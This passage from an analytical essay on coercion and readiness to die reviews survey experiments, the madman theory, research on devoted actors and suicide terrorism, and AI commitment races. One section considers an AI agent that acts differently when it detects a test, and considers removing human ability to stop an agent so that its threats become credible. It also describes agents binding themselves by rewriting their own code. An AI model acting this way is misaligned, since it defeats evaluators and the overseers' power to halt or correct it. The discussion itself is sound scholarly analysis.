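| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

It is puzzling that the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat, since they found it no more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and chose the safer course. In the formal models above, that uncertainty would make no difference, since only the average chance of disaster matters. Another suggestion is that MPs thought they could more easily justify to voters backing down from an unprecedented threat. If either explanation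 is right, automation can make a target more likely to back down without making the threat more credible.

The results on accidents raise a different problem, because fear of an accident weakens the assurance that complying will keep the target safe. If B still faced a probability *q* of disaster after yielding in the game of chicken, B should yield only if the chance of disaster from standing firm were above 0.08 + 0.92*q*. An extra 13 points of accident risk would raise this threshold by about 12 points, almost cancelling the 12.3 points that automation added to the threat's credibility in the first experiment. The participants still became less willing to cross the line. They may have thought that backing down would end both the crisis and the accident risk, or they may have found the whole situation more frightening.

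These surveys can't show whether a government would believe an announcement of automated launch. In the scenario, allied intelligence had already confirmed that the system was on, which removed the hardest part of making the threat believable. Respondents risked nothing by choosing to defend Estonia, and they chose without advisers, allies or a deadline. The experiments also covered only one country's reaction to one crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest", and many respondents did not change their views. The evidence suggests only that people who accept that a machine will carry out a threat are somewhat more inclined to give way.

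### Staking a reputation

Leaders can also make a threat publicly, so that backing down would humiliate them. Political scientists call the resulting loss an audience cost. The strong effect of explicit threats in the British surveys fits this idea, although an explicit threat also makes the consequences clearer to the target.

In the game of chicken, if an ordinary side would lose 20 by breaking a public promise, yielding brings it −18 instead of 2, and its critical risk rises from 8 to 28 percent. That loss would have to exceed 92 before the side preferred certain disaster to yielding. Concern for reputation can therefore make a leader take greater risks, but it can rarely make a threat of certain self-destruction credible by itself, because few leaders would choose to die to avoid embarrassment.

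The opponent has to see both the promise and an audience that would punish the leader for breaking it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports on a survey experiment with British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Participants found other countries' nuclear threats more credible when public opinion was favorable, which suggests that officials pay attention to the audience behind a foreign leader.

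A leader can back out of a reputational commitment without openly canceling it, by citing new information that justifies a change of course or claiming that the opponent never quite crossed the line. Failing to carry out a threat also weakens later ones. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russian officials made nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine and did not act on them, which may have made some respondents doubt the threat over Estonia.

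### Seeming mad

The "madman theory" holds that a leader can gain leverage by appearing irrational. The name comes from Richard Nixon, who, according to his aide H. R. Haldeman, wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, argued that some kinds of perceived madness are more useful than others. A leader may seem mad because he reasons normally from extreme preferences, or because he fails to weigh consequences at all. Either trait may be limited to one situation or part of his general character. McManus compared Adolf Hitler, Nikita Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, and concluded that extreme preferences limited to a particular situation help most in bargaining.

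The formula for accident risk helps explain why. Suppose that a reputation for general madness raises the perceived chance that a leader will carry out his threat from 5 to 30 percent. If it also convinces the opponent that there is a 25 percent chance he will attack after getting what he wants, that first chance must exceed 31 percent for yielding to make sense. The opponent therefore won't yield, even though the threat is six times as credible as before. A leader who seems extreme about one province and sensible about everything else gains credibility while giving the opponent less reason to fear an attack after yielding.

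McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) examined a larger number of leaders, using news reports to measure their reputations for madness. Such a reputation harmed general deterrence, meaning the prevention of challenges before any crisis begins, and sometimes harmed deterrence during a crisis. It helped with coercion in a crisis only under certain conditions. Joshua Schwartz, who co-authored the automation experiments, was somewhat more positive in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). In five survey experiments, he found that perceived madness gave leaders limited advantages over foreign adversaries but did them significant political harm at home.

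McManus studied real leaders, but those with a reputation for madness may have differed in other ways from those with calmer reputations. Schwartz could isolate the effect of seeming mad, but only in hypothetical situations. Both found the benefits narrow. Seeming mad can also hurt a leader at home, but if he reassures his own public that he is only acting, he reassures his opponent too.

### Holding values that make the act worthwhile

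Someone who thinks a cause is worth dying for does not need to use a device or act strangely. The opponent therefore has less to observe and must infer the person's values from past conduct.

Giving up money for the cause is weak evidence of devotion. In the game of chicken, an ordinary bluffer gains 8 by winning instead of yielding, so he would spend up to 8 on a convincing display of devotion, and a sincere person who hardly minds disaster has no reason to spend more. Running a risk of death separates the two better, because death is a much greater loss to the bluffer. If disaster means a loss of 90, the bluffer would not accept more than an 8 percent chance of it, even if victory were certain afterward. He would therefore not do what someone who knowingly runs a 20 percent risk for the same prize has done.

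Nobody can show in this way that he would accept certain death, so opponents must judge him partly by other members of his group who died. They may judge wrongly, because what makes people ready to die varies by person and situation. Even if they judge someone's devotion correctly, they may misjudge what it would lead him to do.

### Checking an AI agent's commitment

An AI agent offers evidence that no human can provide, because others can copy it and read its program. *Program Equilibrium* (2004), by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz, studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. In a game where both sides would do well by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat, a program can cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and cheat otherwise. If both players submit this program, they will cooperate, and neither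 gains by switching to another. Being readable would also help make threats believable. In a game of chicken, an agent could submit a program that stands firm whatever the other program contains, and an opponent able to read it would have to yield.

Modern AI agents are much harder to read because their behavior depends on weights, the billions of numbers that a neural network acquires in training, and nobody can look through these and find a rule such as "never yield". An opponent who has the weights can still learn far more about the agent than any government can learn about a foreign leader, by running a copy in thousands of simulated confrontations and counting how often it yields.

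The inspection would not have to be very good. Suppose 4 percent of the agents that announce they will stand firm are genuine and the rest are bluffing. If an inspection clears all the genuine ones and exposes slightly more than half of the bluffers, more than 8 percent of the agents that pass are genuine, and an ordinary opponent should yield to any agent that passes. Assurances need stronger evidence. An opponent asked to disarm, for example, may want to be almost certain that the agent won't attack afterward.

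Simulated confrontations could still mislead, because an agent that can tell when it is being tested may stand firm in the test but back down in a real confrontation. The opponent also needs to know that the agent it faces is running the weights it inspected. Special hardware can attest which program a computer is running, but not what instructions the owner will give the agent or what the agent may have arranged beforehand, such as a separate program to call off the attack.

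The most obvious hidden override is the owner. A company might train an agent to accept its own deletion, but the company still wouldn't want to lose its data center. If an employee can stop the agent mid-task, the opponent is really facing the employee, who may have as much to lose in a disaster as anyone. Making the agent's threat fully credible would require removing the employee's ability to stop it, and that ability is also one of the main protections against an agent that goes wrong.

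Publishing the weights can also defeat its own purpose. An opponent with a copy can test messages on it until one makes the agent back down. States have the same reason to keep the source code of an automated launch system secret. This secrecy also makes it hard to prove that a commitment does not exist. One participant in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* observed that checking pledges to keep AI out of decisions to use nuclear weapons would require knowing how each country's military uses AI, which is a well-kept secret.

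Deploying an agent publicly can provide evidence of whether it keeps its word without giving its weights away, because thousands of people who bargain with copies of it can compare notes. Copies also let an AI model benefit from a reputation for self-destruction, since one can destroy itself while the others keep bargaining. But the record may prove less than it seems to. An agent that regards its copies as interchangeable loses little when one of them ends, so its conduct in that case is weak evidence of what it would do if every copy, or its owner, were at risk. A record from low-stakes bargaining is also poor evidence of how the agent would act in a large conflict, because an agent planning to bluff once would have good reason to be honest until then. The developer can also retrain the model, and the record would then describe a different agent.

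An agent could avoid some of these problems by placing its commitment outside itself. It might deposit money with a public program that destroys the money if the agent yields, and that is short enough for anyone to read. In the game of chicken, a deposit worth more than 92 would make the agent prefer certain disaster to yielding. But simple programs can only respond to simple events, and a clever agent might find a way to yield that the program doesn't detect.

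For more complicated commitments, the two sides could let a trusted third party examine both agents and report only its conclusion. This seems more practical for agreements than for threats, because the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is genuine and may do better by refusing to look. But if the agent has bound itself anyway, the target will refuse to yield to a commitment it never saw, and both will suffer the disaster.

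## People who accept death for a cause, and what it wins them

Psychologists and anthropologists have questioned fighters, prisoners and people living in war zones to find out who would really die for a cause. Political scientists have studied what groups gain from members who are ready to die, mostly by counting suicide attacks and the concessions that followed them.

### Devoted actors

Devoted actors are people who will make extreme sacrifices for a group and for values they believe should not be traded for anything. In *What Sustains Wars*, the anthropologist Atran (2025) contrasts them with rational actors, who give up a goal once the losses from pursuing it outweigh its value. He reviews about twenty years of research, much of it by his own group, and argues that devotion comes from identity fusion and sacred values.

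Identity fusion is a feeling of oneness with a group or cause so strong that defending it feels like defending oneself. The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues developed the idea. In one test, people see a small circle labeled "Me" and a large circle representing the group, often marked with its flag. They drag the small circle to show their relationship with the group, and they count as fused only if they put it at the very center of the large one. Other tests measure how strongly people agree with statements such as "I am one with my position on gun control".

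A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for money or any other material benefit. It need not be religious, and Atran's examples include the presumption of innocence as well as God's commandments. Researchers usually ask whether any benefit would make someone give the value up, but sometimes they offer real money. In one test, people could earn money by anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and then burning it.

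Some psychologists call these values "pseudo-sacred" because American students were willing to compromise them when enough was at stake, such as many lives. Atran answers that people in real wars have fought and died for such values. This shows how much those people would give for their values, but not that they would have refused every possible trade.

In the game of chicken, fusion and sacred values would plausibly change different payoffs. Someone fused with a group may count his own death as a smaller loss if the group lives on, which lowers *d*. Someone defending a sacred value finds yielding worse, which lowers *s*. Suppose fusion cuts the disaster loss from 90 to 40, and a sacred value turns the result of yielding from a gain of 2 into a loss of 30. Fusion alone raises the critical risk from 8 to 16 percent, and the sacred value alone raises it to 40 percent. Together they raise it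 to 80 percent, because fusion shrinks the denominator of the fraction and the sacred value increases the numerator. But if the disaster would destroy the group too, fusion makes *d* larger and the person more cautious.

### What people say they would sacrifice

Atran reports a combined effect of this kind in four places.

| People questioned | Group | Sacred value | Share who were devoted actors |
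|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of two Moroccan neighborhoods, 2014 | Islamist comrades | Strict Islamic law | About a third |
| Representative sample of Gazans, 2025 | Palestine | Strict Islamic law | About a fifth |
| Spaniards, 2014 | Spain | Democracy | 12% |
| 613 Taiwanese reservists, first responders and others, 2025 | Taiwan | Democracy | 49% |

In Morocco and Gaza, only people who were fused with the group and also held the value sacred scored above the midpoint of the scale for willingness to make sacrifices, including fighting and dying. In Spain, even people with both traits scored below the midpoint, and they scored higher than others only after the researchers had reminded them of terrorist threats.

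The percentages can't be used to rank the countries, because the Moroccan neighborhoods had a history of young people joining jihadist groups, and the researchers chose the Taiwanese because they would be called on directly in an invasion. A government thinking of invading Taiwan might take some notice of the 49 percent. But moving a slider on a screen requires no sacrifice, so even people who would surrender on the first day can easily do it.

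Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) cast doubt on half of Atran's account in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*. In six studies, they asked 1,272 people how willing they were to fight or even die for their position on gun control or abortion. They compared fusion and sacred values with a third possible cause, moral conviction, the sense that a position follows from one's own beliefs about right and wrong. The table shows how many points higher people scored on a seven-point scale of willingness for each extra point of fusion, sacred values or moral conviction, holding the other two constant. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

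| Study | People analyzed | Cause | Fusion | Sacred values | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 291 Americans | Guns | 0.18 | 0.08 | – |
| 2 | 108 Americans | Guns | 0.37 | – | – |
| 3 | 113 Americans | Guns | 0.14 (borderline) | – | – |
| 4 | 275 Americans | Abortion | 0.29 | – | – |
| 5 | 288 Americans | Abortion | 0.35 | – | 0.24 |
| 6 | 197 Spaniards | Abortion | 0.24 | – | – |

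Fusion was the best predictor throughout. Sacred values added little once the researchers accounted for fusion, and neither ever strengthened the other's effect. Together, the three measures explained between 12 and 28 percent of the differences in people's willingness, leaving most of the differences unexplained.

Martel and colleagues suggest that sacred values may matter more in conflicts between groups, which their studies did not emphasize. That could explain why Atran found a combined effect in Gaza and they found none among Americans arguing about guns. In some later work on devoted actors, researchers also used fusion with a value as a stand-in for holding it sacred, so the two are hard to tell apart. The evidence for fusion is stronger than the evidence for sacred values.

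The sixth study also tested the effect of challenging people's views of themselves. Some participants were told that a team of psychologists disagreed with their own assessment of how shy, stubborn or nervous they were. In this group, each point of fusion went with 0.43 more points of willingness, compared with 0.14 among those who received no feedback. The feedback was invented and the threat was mild, but the result suggests that belittling people who are fused with a cause may increase their willingness.

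### Prisoners and fighters

In *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2022) interviewed 350 men, many with violent criminal records, in 35 Spanish prisons and analyzed the answers of 277. Of these, 57 were jihadists, including participants in the 2004 Madrid train bombings, 79 belonged to Latino gangs, 94 were Muslims convicted of other crimes, and 47 belonged to local criminal bands. Each man described his life and then filled in a questionnaire about his group and his most important value. That value was religion for the jihadists and the other Muslims, and honor for the gangs and bands.

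The jihadists were about as willing as the Latino gang members to make sacrifices for their group, but they were more willing than any of the others to make sacrifices for their value. People who felt a sense of injustice and discrimination tended to be more willing to make sacrifices, while those attached to their family or to the justice system tended to be less willing.

The researchers originally planned to ask prisoners about dying for a cause, but they dropped the question because it made some of the 52 prisoners in a preliminary study uneasy, especially the jihadists. The final questionnaire asked instead about sacrifices such as giving up prison income or contact with family, or moving to a prison farther from home. Prisoners in the preliminary study had rated these as extreme sacrifices too, and Gómez and colleagues treat willingness to make them as a proxy for willingness to fight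 and die. This is a large inference, because a prisoner might accept a worse prison for his religion but not want to die for it.

Atran adds that the jihadists felt as fused with their group as they had when they were sentenced, on average almost five years earlier, while the gang members felt less fused than they had then. But each man reported his past and present feelings in the same interview, so a jihadist who is still loyal may remember always having been loyal even if he wasn't.

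Evidence about what people actually did is scarcer. Martel and colleagues cite research from the 2011 Libyan civil war showing that militiamen fused with their battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for supply work. In Iraq between 2015 and 2018, Atran's group questioned members and supporters of forces fighting for or against the Islamic State. Those most willing to fight and die were fused with their comrades, held sacred values, and thought spiritual strength more important than weapons and numbers.

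The researchers had planned to measure how strong each side seemed by showing fighters two bodies on tablets, with muscles that could be made larger or smaller. Fighters from the Islamic State and from the PKK, a Marxist Kurdish group, threw down the tablets and said that physical strength was irrelevant. These two groups expressed the greatest willingness to sacrifice, and their casualties and time at the front supported this. The comparison can't show that fusion made them fight, because fighting and suffering together may also create fusion.

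Many of the most devoted fighters in Iraq put their values above their families and comrades. When Atran's team asked them to imagine that their group had abandoned those values, the most devoted chose the values and rejected the group. Such fighters may not hold back for the sake of those they love, so a threat that would destroy their own people is more believable and more dangerous when it comes from them.

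Atran says that since the Second World War, revolutionaries and insurgents willing to sacrifice themselves have prevailed against armies and police with four to ten times their resources. But that ratio describes only those who won. The Islamic State's fighters lost Mosul, though they were as devoted as any he studied.

This kind of devotion may help to defeat an attack, but it can deter one only if the potential attacker recognizes it in time, and outsiders often don't. General Scott Berrier, the director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress in 2022 that he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight Russia and called this "a bad assessment". In 2014 American officials overestimated the will to fight of the Iraqi army, which collapsed before a much smaller force from the Islamic State.

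### When a better offer makes things worse

If someone refuses to yield, an opponent can try to make yielding more attractive. In the game of chicken, raising the result of yielding from 2 to 5 lowers the critical risk from 8 to 5 percent, so a payment should make a stubborn person a little more flexible. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) found in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* that a payment can make people less flexible.

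Researchers questioned 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises in question. Some also refused any trade, however great the benefit to their people. These "moral absolutists", as the researchers called them, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and more than 80 percent of the refugees.

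Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with the refugees, the versions were these:

- Palestinians would give up the right to return to their homes in Israel, and there would be two states.
- The deal would be the same, but the United States and the European Union would also give Palestine a billion dollars a year for 100 years.
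- The deal would be the same, without the money, but Israel would give up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

Among the students and settlers, those who were not absolutists were less angry and supported violence less when the deal included an extra benefit, as an economist would expect. In all three populations, the extra benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. This happened even in versions where the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of the other side's violence, rather than money.

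A symbolic sacrifice by the other side had the opposite effect. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students and the odds that absolutist refugees would report feeling joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response by three-quarters. Ginges and colleagues found that the concession did not make participants more confident that the parties would carry out the deal, so greater confidence in the deal does not seem to explain these effects.

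These offers were hypothetical, the researchers had chosen the groups for their importance to the conflict, and many respondents were estimating how their own side would react, not how they would react themselves. But Atran met the same reaction in person. When he asked Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, about a deal that included American aid for rebuilding, Abu Marzouk grew angry and said, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." He was more receptive to an Israeli apology for 1948, though he said it would not be enough. Atran grants that leaders who talk this way may be posturing.

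An offer that feels like a bribe makes yielding more shameful. If this lowers the value of yielding from 2 to −10, the critical risk in the game of chicken rises from 8 to 20 percent. Threats can have a similar effect. Atran reports that international sanctions on Iran increased support for the nuclear program among some Iranians, mostly rural and religious supporters of the government, who had come to see the program as a sacred mission. Offers and threats suited to an ordinary bargainer may therefore make a devoted actor less willing to yield.

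### What suicide campaigns have won

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) argued that groups use suicide attacks because they work. He searched world news reports for every suicide attack from 1980 to 2001 and found 188, all but nine of which belonged to 16 organized campaigns. By his account, every campaign sought to make a democracy withdraw its forces from land that the attackers saw as their homeland. Eleven had ended by 2001, and in six of those the target government had moved toward the attackers' aims.

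Pape applied Schelling's phrase "the rationality of irrationality" to campaigns of suicide attacks. Dying may be irrational for the individual attacker, but it helps the organization persuade the public that more attacks are coming. Governments usually hope to deter terrorists by threatening to punish them. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Americans could hope that Timothy McVeigh's capture and conviction would discourage others who shared his views. They could not hope for the same after September 11, because the hijackers had died in the attacks.

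A group can also use self-destruction for compellence more easily than Schelling's lone man with a bomb, because the rest of the group survives when one member dies. It can honor the dead as martyrs and support their families, which makes others more likely to follow and raises expectations of further attacks. It can also stop attacking, and Pape found that groups usually kept the ceasefires they announced for at least some months, which gave a target some reason to think that conceding would bring relief.

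Readiness to die also makes attacks deadlier, because the attacker needs no escape route and can adjust the plan until the last moment. Excluding September 11 and the attackers' own deaths, suicide attacks killed an average of 13 people each, compared with fewer than one for terrorist incidents as a whole. That gap exaggerates the effect of being willing to die, because groups that send someone to die often try to kill as many people as possible, while many other terrorists want publicity and avoid killing.

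Pape's six successes were as follows.

| Campaign | What followed | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah against the United States and France, 1983 | Both withdrew from Lebanon | Lebanon was a minor interest for both |
| Hezbollah against Israel, 1983–85 | Israel withdrew from most of southern Lebanon | Hezbollah also used conventional attacks, and Israel kept a border zone for 15 more years |
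| Tamil Tigers against Sri Lanka, 1990–94 | The government opened talks | The Tigers were also fighting a guerrilla war, and did not get independence |
| Hamas against Israel, April 1994 | Israel withdrew from parts of Gaza | Israel had already promised this in the Oslo Accords |
| Hamas against Israel, 1994–95 | Israel withdrew from some West Bank towns | Israel had promised this too |
| Hamas against Israel, 1997 | Israel released a Hamas leader | Israel was trading him for captured agents |

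The first has the strongest evidence. President Reagan wrote in his memoirs that American troops could not stay and "run the risk of another suicide attack on the Marines". He was worried about the next attack, as Pape's theory predicts.

The withdrawal from Gaza is harder to interpret. Israel had agreed to complete it by April 13, 1994, but in early April the two sides still disagreed about the size of the Palestinian police force and who could prosecute certain crimes. Hamas carried out suicide attacks on April 6 and 13, killing 15 Israelis. On April 18 the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw, in effect accepting the Palestinian position on both points. Hamas had announced five attacks in revenge for a massacre of Palestinians in Hebron and abandoned the other three.

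Pape thinks Hamas could reasonably conclude that the attacks had made Israel move faster. He quotes Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin as saying that the only response to Hamas and the other "enemies of peace" was to speed up the negotiations. But Hamas opposed the Oslo agreement, so Rabin may have wanted to speed up the talks to isolate the group, not to satisfy it.

Pape considered only the first three cases clearly due to pressure from the group, which is three campaigns out of eleven, or 27 percent. He says ordinary military and economic coercion between states works less than a third of the time. On this stricter count, suicide campaigns did no better, although a stricter standard might also lower the figure for states.

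Most of the gains from suicide campaigns were modest and reversible, and Pape expected more ambitious campaigns to fail because suicide attacks cause too little damage to make a state give up something vital to its security or wealth. The target state can also almost always retaliate far more severely against the attackers' community, so the group has to count on the state's restraint. Pape thought this was one reason groups attacked democracies. Kurdish militants, for example, used suicide attacks against Turkey but not against Iraq, which had treated Kurds much more brutally.

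### The missing comparison

Pape concluded that foreign occupation makes suicide terrorism more likely. Ashworth, Clinton and colleagues (2008), in *Design, Inference, and the Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, objected that his data could not show this because he had studied only cases in which suicide attacks occurred, which researchers call sampling on the dependent variable.

Suppose there are 2,000 terrorist attacks, 100 of them suicide attacks, and that occupation motivates 95 of those 100. To tell whether occupation makes an attack more likely to be a suicide attack, we would also need to know the motives behind the other 1,900.

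| | Attacks motivated by occupation | Share that are suicide attacks | Attacks with other motives | Share that are suicide attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 1,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| World B | 1,900 | 5% | 100 | 5% |
| World C | 1,980 | 4.8% | 20 | 25% |

In World A, suicide attacks are far more common where occupation is the motive. In World B, occupation makes no difference, and in World C, suicide attacks are much less common where it is the motive. Someone who collected only the 100 suicide attacks in any of these worlds would find that occupation lay behind 95 percent of them.

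Pape's real data are almost as inconclusive. Ashworth and colleagues took his 188 suicide attacks, 178 of which they counted as motivated by occupation, and his total of 4,155 terrorist attacks for the period. They calculated that occupation could make an attack anywhere from 95.7 percentage points less likely to 94.4 points more likely to be a suicide attack. (The upper limit should apparently be 99.7, which makes the data even less informative.) The same problem affects his claim that religion is not the main cause.

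Pape (2008) replied in *Methods and Findings in the Study of Suicide Terrorism* that the accusation was "simply wrong". He argued that worries about a biased sample carried little weight because he had collected every suicide attack. Good Authority's *Reassessing the reassessment of the logic of suicide terrorism* quotes a concession that the 2003 article made no explicit effort to measure what causes groups to adopt the tactic. Pape said that his 2005 book, *Dying to Win*, had made that effort by including cases without suicide terrorism. He also argued that occupation was a necessary condition for suicide terrorism.

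In a rejoinder, Ashworth and colleagues answered that even a complete list of suicide attacks can't show what makes them more likely, because it leaves out the cases where no attack occurred. If a medical examiner found that all 16 people who died in a town last week had drunk a certain beverage, it would sound alarming until one learned that the beverage was water, which the survivors drank too. Knowing that a condition is necessary for an outcome also says little about how likely the outcome is when the condition is met. People generally have to leave the house to be hit by a bus, but very few of those who go out are hit.

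They also doubted that the condition was necessary. A researcher using Pape's method in 1986 would have concluded that only Shia extremists carry out suicide attacks, but the Tamil Tigers, who were not Muslim, began the next year. By 2008 a terrorism database listed 50 suicide attacks since 2003 in Pakistan, which was neither a democracy nor under occupation in Pape's sense. They also found that the list of occupations in the book's comparison included Iraq but not Afghanistan, and left out Germany, Japan and South Korea, where American troops had been stationed throughout.

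I think Ashworth and colleagues have the stronger argument, but it concerns why groups adopt suicide attacks, not directly what the attacks achieve. Pape's count of concessions also lacks a comparison with similar groups that did not use suicide attacks. If those groups did equally well, six successes in eleven campaigns would mean little. Pape does compare each cause with its own past, and says that all but the Kurdish one in Turkey gained more after the group adopted suicide attacks than before. But other things changed too, including guerrilla pressure, peace talks and the target's own politics.

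### How often terrorism gets its way

Assaf Moghadam (2006), in *Suicide Terrorism, Occupation, and the Globalization of Martyrdom*, reanalyzed three of the campaigns in Pape's book and put the success rate of suicide campaigns at 24 percent, not the book's 54 percent. He also argued that occupation explains an older, local pattern of attacks better than a newer, global one that had reached countries such as Indonesia, Jordan and the United Kingdom.

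In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms criticized the range of Pape's cases and what he counted as success. Ten of the eleven completed campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey. Pape counted Israel's limited withdrawals of the mid-1990s as two victories, although he had noted that the number of Israeli settlers grew greatly in the same period. Abrahms saw these as occasional tactical gains that left the groups' main aims unmet.

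Abrahms took all 28 groups that the American State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 and compared their stated aims with what happened. Together the groups had 42 policy aims and achieved three of them, or 7 percent. Hezbollah achieved two of the three by driving foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and again in 2000. Groups that attacked civilians more often than military targets consistently failed, whatever their aims. One possible reason is that extreme violence makes the side under attack doubt that the group would stop if it got what it wanted.

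The 7 percent success rate is probably too low. Some of the aims were enormous, such as destroying Israel or bringing about a communist revolution in Greece, and a group could win a good deal without achieving them. The list also included only groups still active after 2001, so it missed any that had won and laid down their arms before then. Most of what Abrahms counted was terrorism in general, so his figure provides little evidence about whether a group with members ready to die does better than one without them.

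Pape and Abrahms disagree less about large demands than their percentages suggest, since both found that states rarely give up anything they consider vital. Readiness to die makes a group harder to defeat and its threat of another attack more credible, but it does not make its demands less painful to grant. It may have won some smaller demands that would otherwise have failed, most plausibly the withdrawals from Lebanon. Testing this would require comparing similar campaigns with and without people willing to die, and neither Pape's count nor Abrahms's does so.

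## How the leverage leads to escalation

Readiness to die can win concessions, but if nobody gives in, it can make a disaster more likely. Two sides may have bound themselves to incompatible demands, or one side may keep repeating a threat until its opponent will no longer tolerate it. The opponent may attack first because it sees no other way to be safe, or refuse to comply because it doubts that complying will protect it. An irrevocable threat can also be triggered by mistake.

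### Incompatible commitments

In a game of chicken, both drivers want to be the first to throw out the steering wheel. This can start a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before the other does. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for advanced AI agents that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they will give in to a credible threat unless they expect this to invite too many more threats. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

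Each side is tempted to commit before learning what the other has done. Suppose A is sure that B will bind itself while A stops to check. A then gets 2 by checking, because it will have to yield. If A commits at once, it gets 10 if B is still free to yield and −90 if B isn't. A should therefore commit without checking if it thinks the chance that B has already bound itself is below 8 percent, which is A's critical risk. If A's loss from disaster is only 10, this limit rises to 40 percent. If two agents independently commit without checking as often as these limits allow, they collide in 0.64 percent of meetings when both have a loss of 90, and in 16 percent when both have a loss of 10.

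Agents can also come into conflict without meaning to exploit anyone. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but have different ideas of what counts as bullying. They meet years later and end up in all-out war. Suppose two such agents, A and B, have to divide 100 hours on a computer. A can use all 100, B can use at most 50, and neither gets any time without a deal. One rule for fair division, the Nash bargaining solution, maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them 50 hours. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, which is about 67 hours for A and 33 for B. If each agent has committed itself to the rule that favors it, A demands about 67 hours and B demands 50, so they can't avoid a fight with only 100 hours to divide.

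One objection is that a capable agent would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each gains by committing before the others. Another objection is that people seldom make devastating threats or fight ruinous wars over them. He answers that people can't simply choose to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI might do so by changing its own code, and that some AI bullies may be harder to punish than human ones. He hopes that any agent foolish enough to commit so hastily would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he would not count on it.

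The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by making its own commitment before simulating its opponent. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

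Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. His argument explains why agents would have a motive to race, but not how often they would act on it. The motive is weaker if an agent can't prove that it has bound itself. Agents could also avoid a collision by making their commitments conditional, for example by promising to stand firm only if the other side has not already committed to doing so, or by leaving room to renegotiate.

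### Using the threat again

A person who is ready to die can carry out a suicidal threat only once, but he can make it as often as it works. An opponent who expects further demands has more reason to stand firm. In the game of chicken, B gets 5 if both sides yield and 2 if only B does, so B loses 3 with each concession. If B expects one more demand after this one, yielding now is worth −1 instead of 2, and its critical risk rises from 8 to 11 percent (assuming that the demands would end if B stood firm and won). If B sees a 10 percent chance that A will never yield, it should therefore give in to a single demand but stand firm if it expects another. If it expected 31 more, it would prefer certain disaster to yielding. By demanding too much, A can turn an ordinary opponent into one that never yields, and A may not notice because B has always given in before.

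Some evidence suggests that targets think this way. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) cites research by Todd Sechser, who found that states were more likely to resist a challenger that was nearby, had been aggressive toward them before or could project military power over long distances. All three traits make further demands more likely, but some could also affect how believable the original threat was. Sechser acknowledged that his data could not prove that fear of future demands explained the resistance.

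Granting a demand is safer if doing so weakens the threat. The concluding chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes such a case. In 2016 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped to pay for their care. The money supported the refugees in Turkey, which weakened the threat. Concessions do not weaken a threat based on a readiness to die in this way, so the actor can use it again to demand more. An actor devoted only to defending what it already has would not make further demands, but its opponent may not know that this is its only aim.

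### Attacking an opponent that cannot be deterred

Governments usually meet a threat of attack with a threat of retaliation. If the other side does not mind retaliation, the government can give way, rely on its defenses, or try to destroy the other side's ability to attack. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration argued that traditional deterrence would not stop terrorists who sought martyrdom, and that the United States should be ready to act first.

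Ellsberg's formula for a surprise attack shows how one side's leverage can push the other to attack first. Suppose B values peace at 0, striking first at −30 and being struck first at −90. B's critical risk is then 30/90, or 33 percent, and it will attack if it thinks its chance of being attacked is higher than that. B's estimate of that chance rises when it learns that A does not fear retaliation. If A also uses its leverage to extract concessions, peace becomes less valuable to B. If the value of peace drops to −15, B's critical risk falls to 15/75, or 20 percent. A may in turn attack sooner because it expects B to disarm it.

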